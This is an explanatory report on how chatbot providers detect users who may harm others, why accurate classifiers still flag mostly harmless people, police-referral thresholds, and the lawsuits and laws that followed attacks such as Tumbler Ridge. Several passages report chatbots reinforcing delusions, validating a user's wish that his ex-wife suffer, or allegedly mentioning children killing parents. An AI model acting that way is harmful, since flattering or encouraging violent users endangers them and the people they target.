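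Professionals use structured checklists to make their judgements more consistent. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* applies the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) to Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. He disclosed his intent only in a post made about a minute before the attack. He had posted less and less during the previous week and nothing the day before. A system that searched for explicit threats would have left about a minute to act, and one that searched for rising activity would have found a decline. Applying a checklist to a known attacker also can't show how many harmless people would fit it.

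A better test is to assess people first and then see what they do. In a 2012 *BMJ* paper, Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples covering nearly 25,000 people. Tools designed to predict violence were better at identifying safe people than dangerous ones. In the typical sample, 41% of those rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit violence, compared with 9% of those rated low risk. The people assessed were largely prisoners and psychiatric patients, among whom violence is far more common than among chatbot users, and the assessors often had interviews and case files.

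### What published tests measure

Some researchers classify the chatbot's replies instead of trying to judge the user's intentions. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight kinds of reply, such as claiming to have emotions, promising to agree with the user whatever happens, and helping the user to monitor someone secretly. They reason that harm depends on circumstances the provider can't see, whereas the provider can see and change what its model writes.

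Their best detector had two steps. A statistical model that needs little computing power screened every reply, and a large language model checked only those the first model marked as suspicious. On replies labelled by a person, the detector's average precision was 86% and its average recall 76%. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the screening step cut the number of checks by the large model by 97.1%. When the team ran their detectors on the DelusionEval conversations, flagged replies clustered together far more often than they would by chance, so a provider could learn more from a run of them than from any single one.

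These figures would not carry over to a search for dangerous users. The team left out prompts that asked for fiction or role-play, which are the hardest cases here. The labelled replies also came from a sample chosen to include plenty of examples of each behaviour, so precision would be lower in ordinary use. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose that 300 of 1,000 test items are bad. A detector with 76% recall and 86% precision finds 228 of them and wrongly flags about 37 of the 700 good ones, or 5.3%. On a million ordinary items, of which only 1,000 are bad, the same detector would find 760 and wrongly flag about 53,000, so its precision would drop to 1.4%.

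*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) comes closer to judging the user. Simulated users talked to Replika, and a language model sorted their messages into categories that included hostile aggression, harmful belief and "risk intent". On 100 exchanges that people had also labelled, the model put the user's message in exactly the same categories as they did 72% of the time. This is a strict measure, because a message could belong to several categories and a partly correct answer counted as wrong. But the simulated users followed scenarios designed to be harmful, and a real angry person may be much less clear about what he means.

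There seems to be no public benchmark for the most important task, which is recognising from a long conversation that a user intends to hurt someone. A good benchmark would contain chats by people who later attacked someone, and many more by people who did not, such as novelists and angry ex-husbands. Researchers would struggle to collect these chats because there are few attackers and the providers hold most of the logs.

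OpenAI has been more open about a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. At one company that tried it early, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags, while at another only one flagged case in four led to a ban, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The two companies measured different things, and their users probably differ too, so precision partly depends on where and how a company uses a classifier. OpenAI could also publish the share of conversations flagged for violence that its reviewers judge to be dangerous.

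### How common these conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show three kinds of distress.

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figure for suicidal users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. WIRED reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users is about 560,000 people, which implies around 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably. OpenAI gave no figure for users who write about hurting someone else.

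In the newest figures, OpenAI reported telling police or other authorities about possible violence more than 200 times between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, or say how many of the referrals concerned a specific person or led to an arrest. If ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users, that would be about one referral for every four million users. The count depends on OpenAI's threshold for referral as well as on how many users are dangerous, so it can't show how many attackers the company missed. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain.

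### Why an accurate test flags mostly harmless people

When attackers are very rare, even an excellent test flags far more harmless people than dangerous ones. The numbers in this example are all assumptions. A chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 will attack someone. A test catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A stricter version still catches 90% of the attackers but wrongly flags only 0.001% of everyone else. Reviewers then read every conversation it flags, and keep 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones.

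| Stage | Attackers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| Test that wrongly flags 0.001% | 90 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 112 |
| After human review of the stricter test's flags | 81 | about 500 | about 1 in 7, or 14% |

The reviewers in this example are very good, since they dismiss 95% of the false flags and only nine of the attackers. Yet six out of seven people they consider dangerous will never attack anyone, and 19 of the 100 attackers are missed. For half of the people they consider dangerous to be attackers, the reviewers would have to dismiss more than 99% of the false flags without dismissing any more attackers.

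Real results would probably be worse. The example assumes that reviewers judge wrongly flagged conversations as accurately as any others, but the reviewers and the test rely on the same text, and a story realistic enough to fool the test may also fool a person. The number of false flags also depends on the period the error rate covers. If 0.001% is the daily rate, the test produces 10,000 false flags a day, or 3.65 million a year.

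The result is much better if the provider tries to recognise threats instead of predicting attacks. Suppose that 10,000 of the billion users are seriously threatening a real person, whether or not they would carry out the threat. With the same error rates, the stricter test and the reviewers would correctly identify 8,100 of them and wrongly identify about 500 other users, so 94% of the people identified would be making serious threats. Most of those 8,100 would still never attack anyone, but a threat may justify a response even if the person who made it would not have acted on it, and the victim may already be afraid.

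Reports from victims improve the odds even more. Suppose that 1,000 people tell a provider that a named user is harassing them, and half of the reports are true. The same reviewers would uphold 450 of the true reports and 25 of the false ones, so about 95% of the reports they upheld would be true. The reviewers would not need to be any more accurate, because people who report a user, as Doe did, would already have greatly narrowed the search.

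## Does acting on a warning sign prevent harm?

Correctly flagging a conversation can protect people only if the provider acts on the flag. The mildest response is to change what the chatbot writes next. A provider can also suggest a crisis line, pass the conversation to a more careful model, alert a relative, close the account, warn the intended victim or call the police. Researchers have tested few of these measures, and they have mostly measured what chatbots or users write afterwards rather than whether violence follows.

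### Changing the reply and offering help

The safety notes that OpenAI's models write about earlier warning signs made ChatGPT's replies safer in tests. The notes seem to have little downside for other users, since OpenAI found no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies written with and without them. Passing a worrying conversation to a better model also looks promising, because GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o when Moore and colleagues replayed the same chats. Neither test could show what a real user would have done next.

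On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced broader limits. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. They can still ask how an attack affected a community or how to spot warning signs. When a user's recent chats suggest possible violence, ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The limit on past attacks covers every dangerous user because it applies to everyone, but it also withholds detail from criminologists. The extra caution won't affect most criminologists, but it works only if OpenAI recognises the warning signs.

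The best evidence that help reduces violence comes from programmes far more intensive than a referral to a crisis line. In 2017 Sara Heller and colleagues reported on a programme for teenage boys in Chicago schools, who met a counsellor in person for weekly group sessions based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers allotted places by lottery, and arrests for violent crime fell by 45–50% while the programme lasted. A crisis line might lead an angry user to something similar, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker acted despite apparently receiving hundreds of suggestions to seek help.

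### Telling someone the user knows

Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. It also said in April that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact it could notify if they might need support.

A relative may know things a provider doesn't, such as whether there is a gun in the house or the user has stopped taking medication. But the person closest to the user may be the one in danger. Soelberg lived with the mother he believed was poisoning him. An alert might have prompted her to leave, or it might have convinced him that she was working with the people he thought were watching him. Before alerting a contact, a provider would have to check whether the user had written about that person.

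### Ending access

Closing an account ends the provider's contribution to any harm, if the user stays away. The closest evidence comes from Reddit, which closed several abusive forums in 2015. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that many of the forums' users left the site and that those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. The study could not show whether those who left became less hateful or just posted elsewhere.

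The ban in the Tumbler Ridge case failed because the user came back, and in Doe's case OpenAI itself restored the man's account. Better classifiers would not have fixed either problem, because OpenAI's software had already flagged both users accurately enough for the company to block them.

After a ban, the provider also can't see whether the user becomes more dangerous while using another company's chatbot or a model that runs on his own computer. A ban is therefore most useful when the chatbot's replies are making him more dangerous. It helps much less when he is only revealing a plan to the chatbot, unless the provider also tells someone who can act.

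### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

OpenAI has described its test for a referral in several ways.

| OpenAI's statement | Test for a referral | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | OpenAI "may" refer the case |
| February 2026, about its decision in June 2025 | "credible and imminent planning" | No referral, because OpenAI saw no such planning |
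| April 2026 | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI notifies the police |

The August wording comes from OpenAI's post about people in distress, in which the company also said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. The distinction between self-harm and violence against others is hard to apply to someone who is both suicidal and violent, as several of the attackers described earlier were.

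The change from "planning" to "risk" lets reviewers act on less evidence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI had worked on the newer criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the change began before the shooting. Apparently nobody applied the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already closed, or the company would have called the RCMP before the attack. Rechecking accounts banned for violence whenever the threshold changes would be an easy precaution.

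Accounts of the old test also differ by one word. The letter refers to "credible and imminent planning", whereas Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes "credible or imminent planning". The families' lawyers will want to know which OpenAI failed to find, because staff who found no planning that was both credible and imminent may still have believed that she had a real plan for a later date. If they found neither credible nor imminent planning, they saw much less to worry about.

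About a dozen employees reviewed her posts before the company decided against a referral, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap*. Under the April 2026 procedure, mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, but OpenAI's description does not identify who makes the final decision. This omission is significant because OpenAI's global affairs team allegedly overruled staff who wanted to call the police.

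The only count OpenAI has published is more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first six months of that year. OpenAI therefore seems to volunteer information about possible violence much more often than the police urgently request it.

### What other providers have disclosed

Anthropic has also reported users to the police. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) describes two referrals within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and notes that Anthropic had published no threshold for either. A week later, Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) cited San Francisco police records of at least nine reports Anthropic had filed during the year over threats to its staff and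 offices. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude, and the company gave the police information identifying those users, even when its own security staff doubted the threats were credible.

These reports don't show how Anthropic would treat a threat to someone outside the company, because a company may accept more false alarms to protect its own employees than to protect a user's former wife.

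Google's long-standing policy on government requests allows it to give a government agency information if it reasonably believes that this could prevent someone's death or serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings. Meta states in its rules on violent content that it works with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm. Both companies wrote these rules for their services in general and didn't specify what someone would have to tell a chatbot to be referred.

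In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters. This measure does not depend on recognising dangerous users, but it does not cover adults. It would have kept J.F. away from the character that allegedly mentioned children killing their parents, provided that the company got his age right.

### What the police can do with a report

Describing a violent fantasy to a chatbot is usually not a crime. The police can still visit the user, check on a possible victim, or take someone who seems dangerously ill to hospital. In places with "red flag" laws, they can also ask a court for an order removing the user's guns. In 2019 a team led by Garen Wintemute described 21 cases in which Californians sought such orders to prevent mass shootings. None of the threatened shootings had taken place when the team wrote, though nobody can know how many would have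 happened without the orders.

A referral in June 2025 might have led to something similar at Tumbler Ridge. But the police had already removed guns from the house once, and the attacker reportedly used different ones. A police visit could have prevented the attack only if officers had kept her away from guns for the next eight months, or if the visit had led to effective treatment.

The case of Darren Zhou, the Florida man who wrote about killing his ex-girlfriend, is the best publicly documented example of what follows a referral. In May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report. An officer who read them thought they showed repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The police then checked on the woman. She had broken up with Zhou by phone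 because she feared his reaction, and she had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages from him.

The referral therefore led the police to a crime already under way, and they could compare Zhou's chats with what he had sent her. His probation bans him from contacting her or having guns and requires him to complete a psychological programme, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). These conditions give her some protection whether or not he would have killed her.

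It is less clear whether the referral prevented a murder. Zhou told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The same article dates his threat to kill her "by the end of this month" to March, whereas 虎嗅网 dates it to May. If he wrote it in March, his deadline had passed weeks before the arrest, which would suggest that the referral was slow and that he had not carried out his threat.

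OpenAI presents its referrals as disrupting violent plots and links to two news reports as evidence. One covers a cyberstalking case in Florida, probably Zhou's. The other covers the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry, according to Rijo. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. If he was planning a murder, the referral may have saved the boy's life, but he may instead have lost almost two months of freedom for writing fiction or venting. He denies guilt, so the case can't yet count as a success or a mistake.

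The cases that become public are likely to be the clearest ones, because a mistaken visit to a user who was writing a novel rarely makes the news.

Some police forces may not know what to do with a referral. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) cites a 1998–99 survey of American police officers. In it, 45% said their stations had received at least one warning from a mental health professional about a violent patient, but only 24% said their stations had specific policies on warning potential victims. The survey is old and covered only two states, but police are even less familiar with warnings from chatbot companies than with warnings from psychiatrists.

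The Tarasoff case shows how a report to the police can fail. Herbert and Young (2002), in *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, point out that the clinicians had called the police and had also tried to persuade Poddar to continue therapy. He broke off contact with his therapist and killed Tarasoff about two months later. The police visit may have made Poddar lose trust in his therapist without making Tarasoff any safer.

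### The homicide study of therapists' duty to warn

After that case, laws meant to save lives required therapists to warn about dangerous patients. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimates that these laws raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 killings per 100,000 people a year.

American states adopted these laws at different times, which let Edwards compare each state before and after the change. His thesis, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), sets out the model, which uses death certificates from 1981 to 2003:

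log of homicide rate = α × mandatory duty + β × discretion to warn + controls + state effect + year effect + error

"Mandatory duty" is 1 in a year when the state required therapists to warn, and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effect removes nationwide changes. The controls include unemployment, police spending, suicide and other crimes. α is the remaining difference associated with the mandatory law, and a value of 0.05 means about 5% more homicides.

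Edwards proposes that patients who know about the duty hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists turn away risky patients for fear of being sued. In one survey he cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. He acknowledges that therapists had an incentive to exaggerate the harm of a law that exposed them to lawsuits. He did not test which of these explanations was right.

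Edwards checked whether the laws merely coincided with a general rise in crime, and found no apparent effect on other offences, such as car theft and robbery. Crack cocaine is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it drove up killings in many cities during the same years and he had no consistent measure of its use. He combined drug deaths for the earlier years with federal cocaine arrests for the later ones.

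The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, killings by people who were in treatment, or would have been without the law, had to rise by half to increase total homicides by 5%. That is a large increase to attribute to a rule that therapists rarely have to use. The estimate may have been higher at first, since Behar's blog post about the 2010 draft is titled *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010).

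Johnson and colleagues' review raises two problems for the homicide result, though it does not challenge it directly. First, Edwards classified 33 states as having a mandatory duty, while an earlier survey had found only 27. He included states whose courts had said only that they were willing to follow *Tarasoff* in a suitable case. Second, therapists knew the laws poorly. In a study the review cites, 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law. Many thought their duty was broader than it was, so therapists may have behaved similarly in states with different laws. This would tend to hide a real effect, but it also makes a large effect more surprising.

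Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that a model like this can give misleading results when states adopt a law at different times and the law's effect changes over the years, because the model partly uses earlier adopters as the comparison for later ones. Reanalysing the data with newer methods would show whether the 5% result still holds.

The study is better evidence of a risk in therapy than of what would happen with chatbots. A reporting duty could cause similar harm if users stopped confiding in a chatbot that had been calming them. But if the chatbot had been agreeing that a user's ex-wife deserved to suffer, ending those conversations might do some good. The user could also move to a chatbot that nobody monitors, in which case the provider would lose its chance to notice him and he would be no better.

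Therapists can reduce the damage a warning does to their relationship with a patient by discussing it with the patient first. In a study that Johnson and colleagues cite, therapists who did this reported that the warning had a positive effect on the relationship or no effect, while warnings without such a discussion harmed it. A chatbot could similarly tell a user who is venting that the company may report serious threats, and ask whether he means what he wrote. This would be unwise in an emergency, because it could prompt him to act sooner.

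The law on therapists also shows how a duty can encourage the wrong response. Herbert and Young note that a warning alone always satisfies the duty, so a therapist who has given one may have a defence against a claim that the patient should have been hospitalised. A provider with a similar duty could report a user to the police and leave the account open.

### How likely the danger has to be

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a user is dangerous. Reporting a dangerous user does an amount of good b, and reporting a harmless one does an amount of harm c. On average, a report does more good than harm if

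p × b > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

p > c ÷ (b + c)

In the earlier example of a test for attackers, about 14% of the users reviewers considered dangerous really were. Suppose a victims' advocate and a privacy advocate both accept this figure and agree about what the police will do. They disagree only about how much a frightening police visit matters compared with an attack that a report might prevent. The values are invented.

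| | Good done by a correct report (b) | Harm done by a wrong report (c) | Report if the danger is above | Result of 100 reports at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' advocate | 20 | 1 | 4.8% | 280 good, 86 harm |
| Privacy advocate | 4 | 1 | 20% | 56 good, 86 harm |

The victims' advocate would report all 100 users and the privacy advocate would report none of them. More data about the users would settle their disagreement only if it moved the probability below 4.8% or above 20%.

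Evidence about how often police prevent an attack after a report could settle this disagreement. In setting b at 20, the victims' advocate assumes that every correct report prevents the attack. If only one in ten does, b falls to 2 and her threshold rises to 33%, so she too would oppose reporting at 14%. The outcomes of OpenAI's referrals therefore matter as much as the accuracy of its classifiers.

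The same rule supports using mild measures at a much lower probability of danger than severe ones. If a more careful reply does 1 unit of good for a dangerous user and only 0.01 units of harm to a harmless one, it is worthwhile once the chance that the user is dangerous exceeds about 1%. A provider could therefore reasonably make ChatGPT more cautious with thousands of users whom it should never report.

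OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" could mean a 5% or a 50% chance of violence, and two reviewers could apply it quite differently. The company's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could clarify the threshold by giving the share of referrals in which police found a real danger.

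## What courts and legislatures have required so far

OpenAI could set and change its own threshold for calling the police because no American or Canadian statute set one. As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's provider owes a duty to someone whom a user attacks or stalks. The few rulings so far are preliminary, and the most important one concerns a boy who used the product himself.

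### How the Garcia case ended

Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025 that Megan Garcia could proceed with all but one of her claims against Character.AI and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

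Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its alleged failure to check users' ages. A claim about ideas expressed in the app, such as a character's dangerous opinion, does not count as a product claim.

The judge declined to call the chatbot's outputs speech at that stage of the case, which left Character.AI free to raise the point again with more evidence. Lawyers and reporters have sometimes overstated this decision. Mealey's, for example, reported in *Judge* (2025) that the outputs "are not protected speech".

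Her reasoning about Google could matter to other companies that support a chatbot without running it. She relied on the allegation that Google gave Character.AI access to its cloud infrastructure and took a substantial part in building its models into the app. Suzanne Adams's estate, which is suing Microsoft as well as OpenAI, could make a similar argument.

The parties later settled on confidential terms, so no jury considered whether the app had caused the boy's death. Conway's order does not bind other judges.

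### The victims' suits

Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 suits against OpenAI in early September. Thirty-seven of the claims then pending came from the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The total therefore reflects the number of people hurt in one attack more than the number of attacks that involved a chatbot.

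| Plaintiff | Court | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge victims and witnesses | Federal, San Francisco | No reported ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams | State, San Francisco | Grouped with other ChatGPT suits; no reported ruling on fault |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg | Federal, California | Proceeding after a judge declined to pause it |
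| Jane Doe | State, San Francisco | Temporary order in April; no reported ruling on fault |
| Widow of a Florida State victim | Federal, Florida | No reported ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss |
| Father of Jonathan Gavalas, against Google | Federal, California | No reported ruling on fault |
| Family of J.F., against Character.AI and Google | Federal, Texas | Companies agreed to settle in January |

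The Tumbler Ridge litigation began in Canada, where Maya Gebala's mother filed a claim in March. Families filed seven suits in California in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

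OpenAI wants the California court to send these cases to British Columbia. It cites the location of the witnesses and argues that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, gun regulation, schools and mental health care. In one motion that Weichel quotes, the company says the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state".

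To decide such requests, American judges first ask whether the foreign court could give the plaintiffs an adequate remedy, then weigh convenience and the public interest in each place. It helps OpenAI that judges usually give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's, and that the prospect of lower damages abroad rarely keeps a case in the United States.

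British Columbia itself chose to sue in San Francisco, which helps the families answer OpenAI's argument that the province has the greater interest in the dispute. The employees who debated a referral, and the messages they exchanged, are also more likely to be in California than in Tumbler Ridge. The judge could attach conditions to a transfer, such as requiring OpenAI to accept the Canadian court's authority and hand over those messages.

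In October, OpenAI challenged a demand for documents in British Columbia, the province where it prefers to litigate. The company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the privacy commissioner's order to produce records for an investigation of the shooting, according to The Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A company can accept a court's authority and still dispute a regulator's demand, but the families can cite the challenge when OpenAI says that evidence would be easier to obtain there.

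If Judge Corley accepts OpenAI's argument about where the suits should be heard, she can dismiss them without deciding whether OpenAI had a duty to act. The most closely watched case on that duty would then start again under Canadian law. So far, the main reported ruling is her order refusing to seal the chats entirely.

The Adams case may also take a long time. Lawyers expect three more suits to join the San Francisco group, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). One concerns a 15-year-old ChatGPT user who killed himself, and the other two concern adult users who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. Grouping the cases should help Adams's estate on questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. It should help less on what OpenAI owed Adams, who took no part in the ChatGPT conversations at issue.

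In the related federal case, OpenAI argued that the suit by Soelberg's estate largely duplicated the suit by his mother's estate (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). Both suits are going ahead, so a state court and a federal court could interpret the same conversations differently.

In April, Doe obtained a court order that made OpenAI cut off her former boyfriend's access for three weeks. This is the closest a court has come to ordering a provider to protect a third party. The order shows that a judge can require a narrow protective step without first deciding the larger question of duty. Because such orders are meant to prevent harm while a case is under way, it does not establish that OpenAI should have cut him off earlier.

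The Florida State suit could produce the first ruling on that argument. OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn, and the widow has answered its free-speech defence. A ruling for OpenAI could end her case, but if she wins, the case would continue and she would still have to prove that ChatGPT's answers contributed to her husband's death.

### Governments as plaintiffs

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Bond, the state alleges that the company failed to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and marketed it as safe, including for children. The suit is mainly about what OpenAI told its customers. A separate criminal investigation of OpenAI by Florida's attorney general concerns harm to others, in the shooting at Florida State University. To convict the company, prosecutors would need to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

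Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was. Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act. Arizona challenges the chatbot's design as well as its marketing, and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged children to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their families.

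In these suits, the states allege that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm or violence and reinforced delusions, but they present this mainly as a danger that OpenAI hid from consumers. OpenAI says it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them.

A state's consumer-protection suit avoids some of the obstacles victims face in their own suits. If the state proves that OpenAI made misleading safety claims, it may be able to win penalties without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular killing. It may also win an order requiring the company to change its practices, which could make the chatbot safer for everyone. But Adams's estate would still have to prove its own case, and a company could correct its advertising without changing how it handles threats.

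British Columbia's suit against OpenAI is the only one by a government that centres on people hurt by a user. Reports date it differently because the province announced its plans before it sued. On 7 July it said it had hired lawyers in Vancouver and California to pursue the company (Q107, *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). It filed the suit on 21 September (Jamaica Observer, *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*, 2026; B.C. government, *Attorney General*, 2026).

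The province's main claim is that OpenAI should have told the police about the attacker. It also alleges that the company boasted of protections for minors and the public that were "inadequate and unenforced", according to Weichel. The second claim resembles the American states' suits, except that the alleged victims were pupils and staff at a school, not customers who had relied on OpenAI's promises. No court has tested either claim.

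### American laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If it knows a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report their crisis referrals to the state each year.

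None of these duties covers a user who threatens someone else. A company could follow the whole statute and still act as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs describe, since OpenAI says ChatGPT urged the attacker hundreds of times to seek help. It is also unclear how far the statute covers general assistants such as ChatGPT.

SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and it does not say that the person must be a user. If a companion chatbot with no suicide protocol talked to a suicidal man who then killed his wife and himself, his wife's family might argue that the missing protocol led to her death as well. Their case would be difficult, because courts generally ask whether a safety statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and this one was meant to prevent self-harm. But the statute preserves other legal duties, so a provider can't defeat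 a negligence claim just by showing that it complied.

New York's law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An earlier bill would also have required protocols for users who spoke of physically or financially harming other people, but legislators left those out of the version they passed.

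In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a broader bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage a child to harm others. The bill also covered chatbots that put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, which is close to a legal definition of sycophancy. Newsom objected that such broad limits might amount to a ban on minors using these products. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that again focus on disclosure, self-harm and minors.

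Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't escape liability for what ChatGPT told Soelberg merely because no employee chose the words. It can still raise other defences, including the argument that the replies did not cause the killing.

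California also regulates the largest AI developers under SB 53, but the statute covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon. The risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A user's plan to attack one school or one former partner falls far below that threshold.

### Bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in autumn 2025 would go further than the state laws. The GUARD Act would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. As introduced, it would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent physical or sexual violence. That provision could protect third parties, but it covers what the chatbot writes, so it would not have required OpenAI to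 report anyone. The word "imminent" might also exclude months of revenge stories.

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and allow people to sue their developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would largely settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Plaintiffs would still have to connect the defect to the attack. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

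States may also hesitate to act alone. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge certain state AI laws and called for a national framework to override them. The order exempted child-safety laws from the framework, but not laws protecting adults from a chatbot's users. This gives legislators another reason to write rules about children.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

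The B.C. government (2026) says it asked Ottawa for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for serious safety concerns or credible risks. A national threshold would settle what a company must do when its staff disagree about a user, as OpenAI's staff reportedly did.

The federal government's Bill C-34 takes a more cautious approach to referrals. It would require companies to give a regulator any criteria they have for alerting the RCMP, which would let officials compare thresholds. OpenAI could have met that particular requirement in 2025 by submitting the test it used when it decided not to call the police. A regulator might have found the test too strict, but only if someone had examined it before the attack.

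### British and European rules

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content. It covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share their output, but a private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

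Those duties require a service to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. They could give third parties some protection, because the offences they cover include threats to kill, harassment and stalking. They don't create a general duty to tell the police about a dangerous user. The Act's specific reporting duty is for child sexual exploitation and abuse.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation with the same effect. Had Suzanne Adams lived in the EU, both rules would have covered harm to her, even though she was not the chatbot's user.

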